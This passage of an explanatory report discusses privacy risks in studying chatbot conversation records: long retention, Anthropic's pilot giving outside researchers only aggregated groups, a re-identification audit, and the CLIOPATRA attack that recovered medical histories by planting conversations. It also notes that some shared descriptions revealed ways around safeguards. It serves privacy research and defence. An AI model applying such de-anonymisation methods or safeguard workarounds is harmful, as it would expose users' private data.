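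Storing records for years may do harm even if nobody misuses them. Someone who is thinking about suicide or leaving a violent partner may not ask for help if they believe the conversation will be kept for years. Tamkin and colleagues worry that users could find even Clio invasive and lose trust. If people confide less, the records also become less useful because they lack the most important conversations.

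The size of this effect is unclear. A company could measure it by randomly assigning new users to different retention periods, telling them how long their records will be kept, and comparing how often each group discusses health or relationships. The company could limit long storage to a panel of volunteers, but they may hold back too. It could check for this by comparing the panel's topics with those of other users. If panel members discussed mental health half as often, investigators would know that the histories were incomplete, but not what was missing.

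### Research without reading the text

Some of the risk comes from the people who study the records. A pilot programme that Anthropic described in August 2026 let outside researchers study conversations without seeing them. Each team wrote its own questions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own servers and gave the team only the resulting groups and counts.

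The researchers could publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, dangerous information, its own confidential information or accuracy. However, the company had the final say on what to share. Its staff read the description of every group before sharing it, and in each study they altered or removed less than 5% of the descriptions, mostly because these revealed ways around its safeguards.

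The method can produce results that a company might not have looked for. The Stanford team found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. METR's sample of coding sessions spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after. But the pilot took about six months from the first partnerships to publication, and Anthropic calls it slow and resource-intensive. It also excluded business customers.

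Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could not identify anyone. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute how reassuring this audit is. They attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the attack's confident answers were almost always right. The attacker had to plant conversations in the data, which Anthropic considers impractical because outsiders learn a study's dates only afterwards and their conversations would have to survive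 random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers who design a study, or people they know, could have inside information.

The 65% figure overstates the risk to a typical user, because the target's conversation was always in the data. In the illustrative service with a billion conversations a month, a study of 250,000 would have a one in 4,000 chance of including any given conversation. The attack also affected a smaller share of conversations in larger datasets. But it got past several layers of protection at once, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks.

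A long-term panel would remove much of the protection that random sampling provides. The data would include all of a member's conversations, perhaps for years, and a relative or colleague might know that the person had joined. Anthropic considers the risk of combining results from several studies low because each uses a new sample from a different period. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on the same sample or followed people over time, as research on slow harm to individuals requires.

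Differential privacy offers stronger mathematical protection for simple counts. It adds enough random noise that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues say the method is difficult to apply to written summaries like Clio's. Even in counts, the noise can hide a harm that has affected only a few people.
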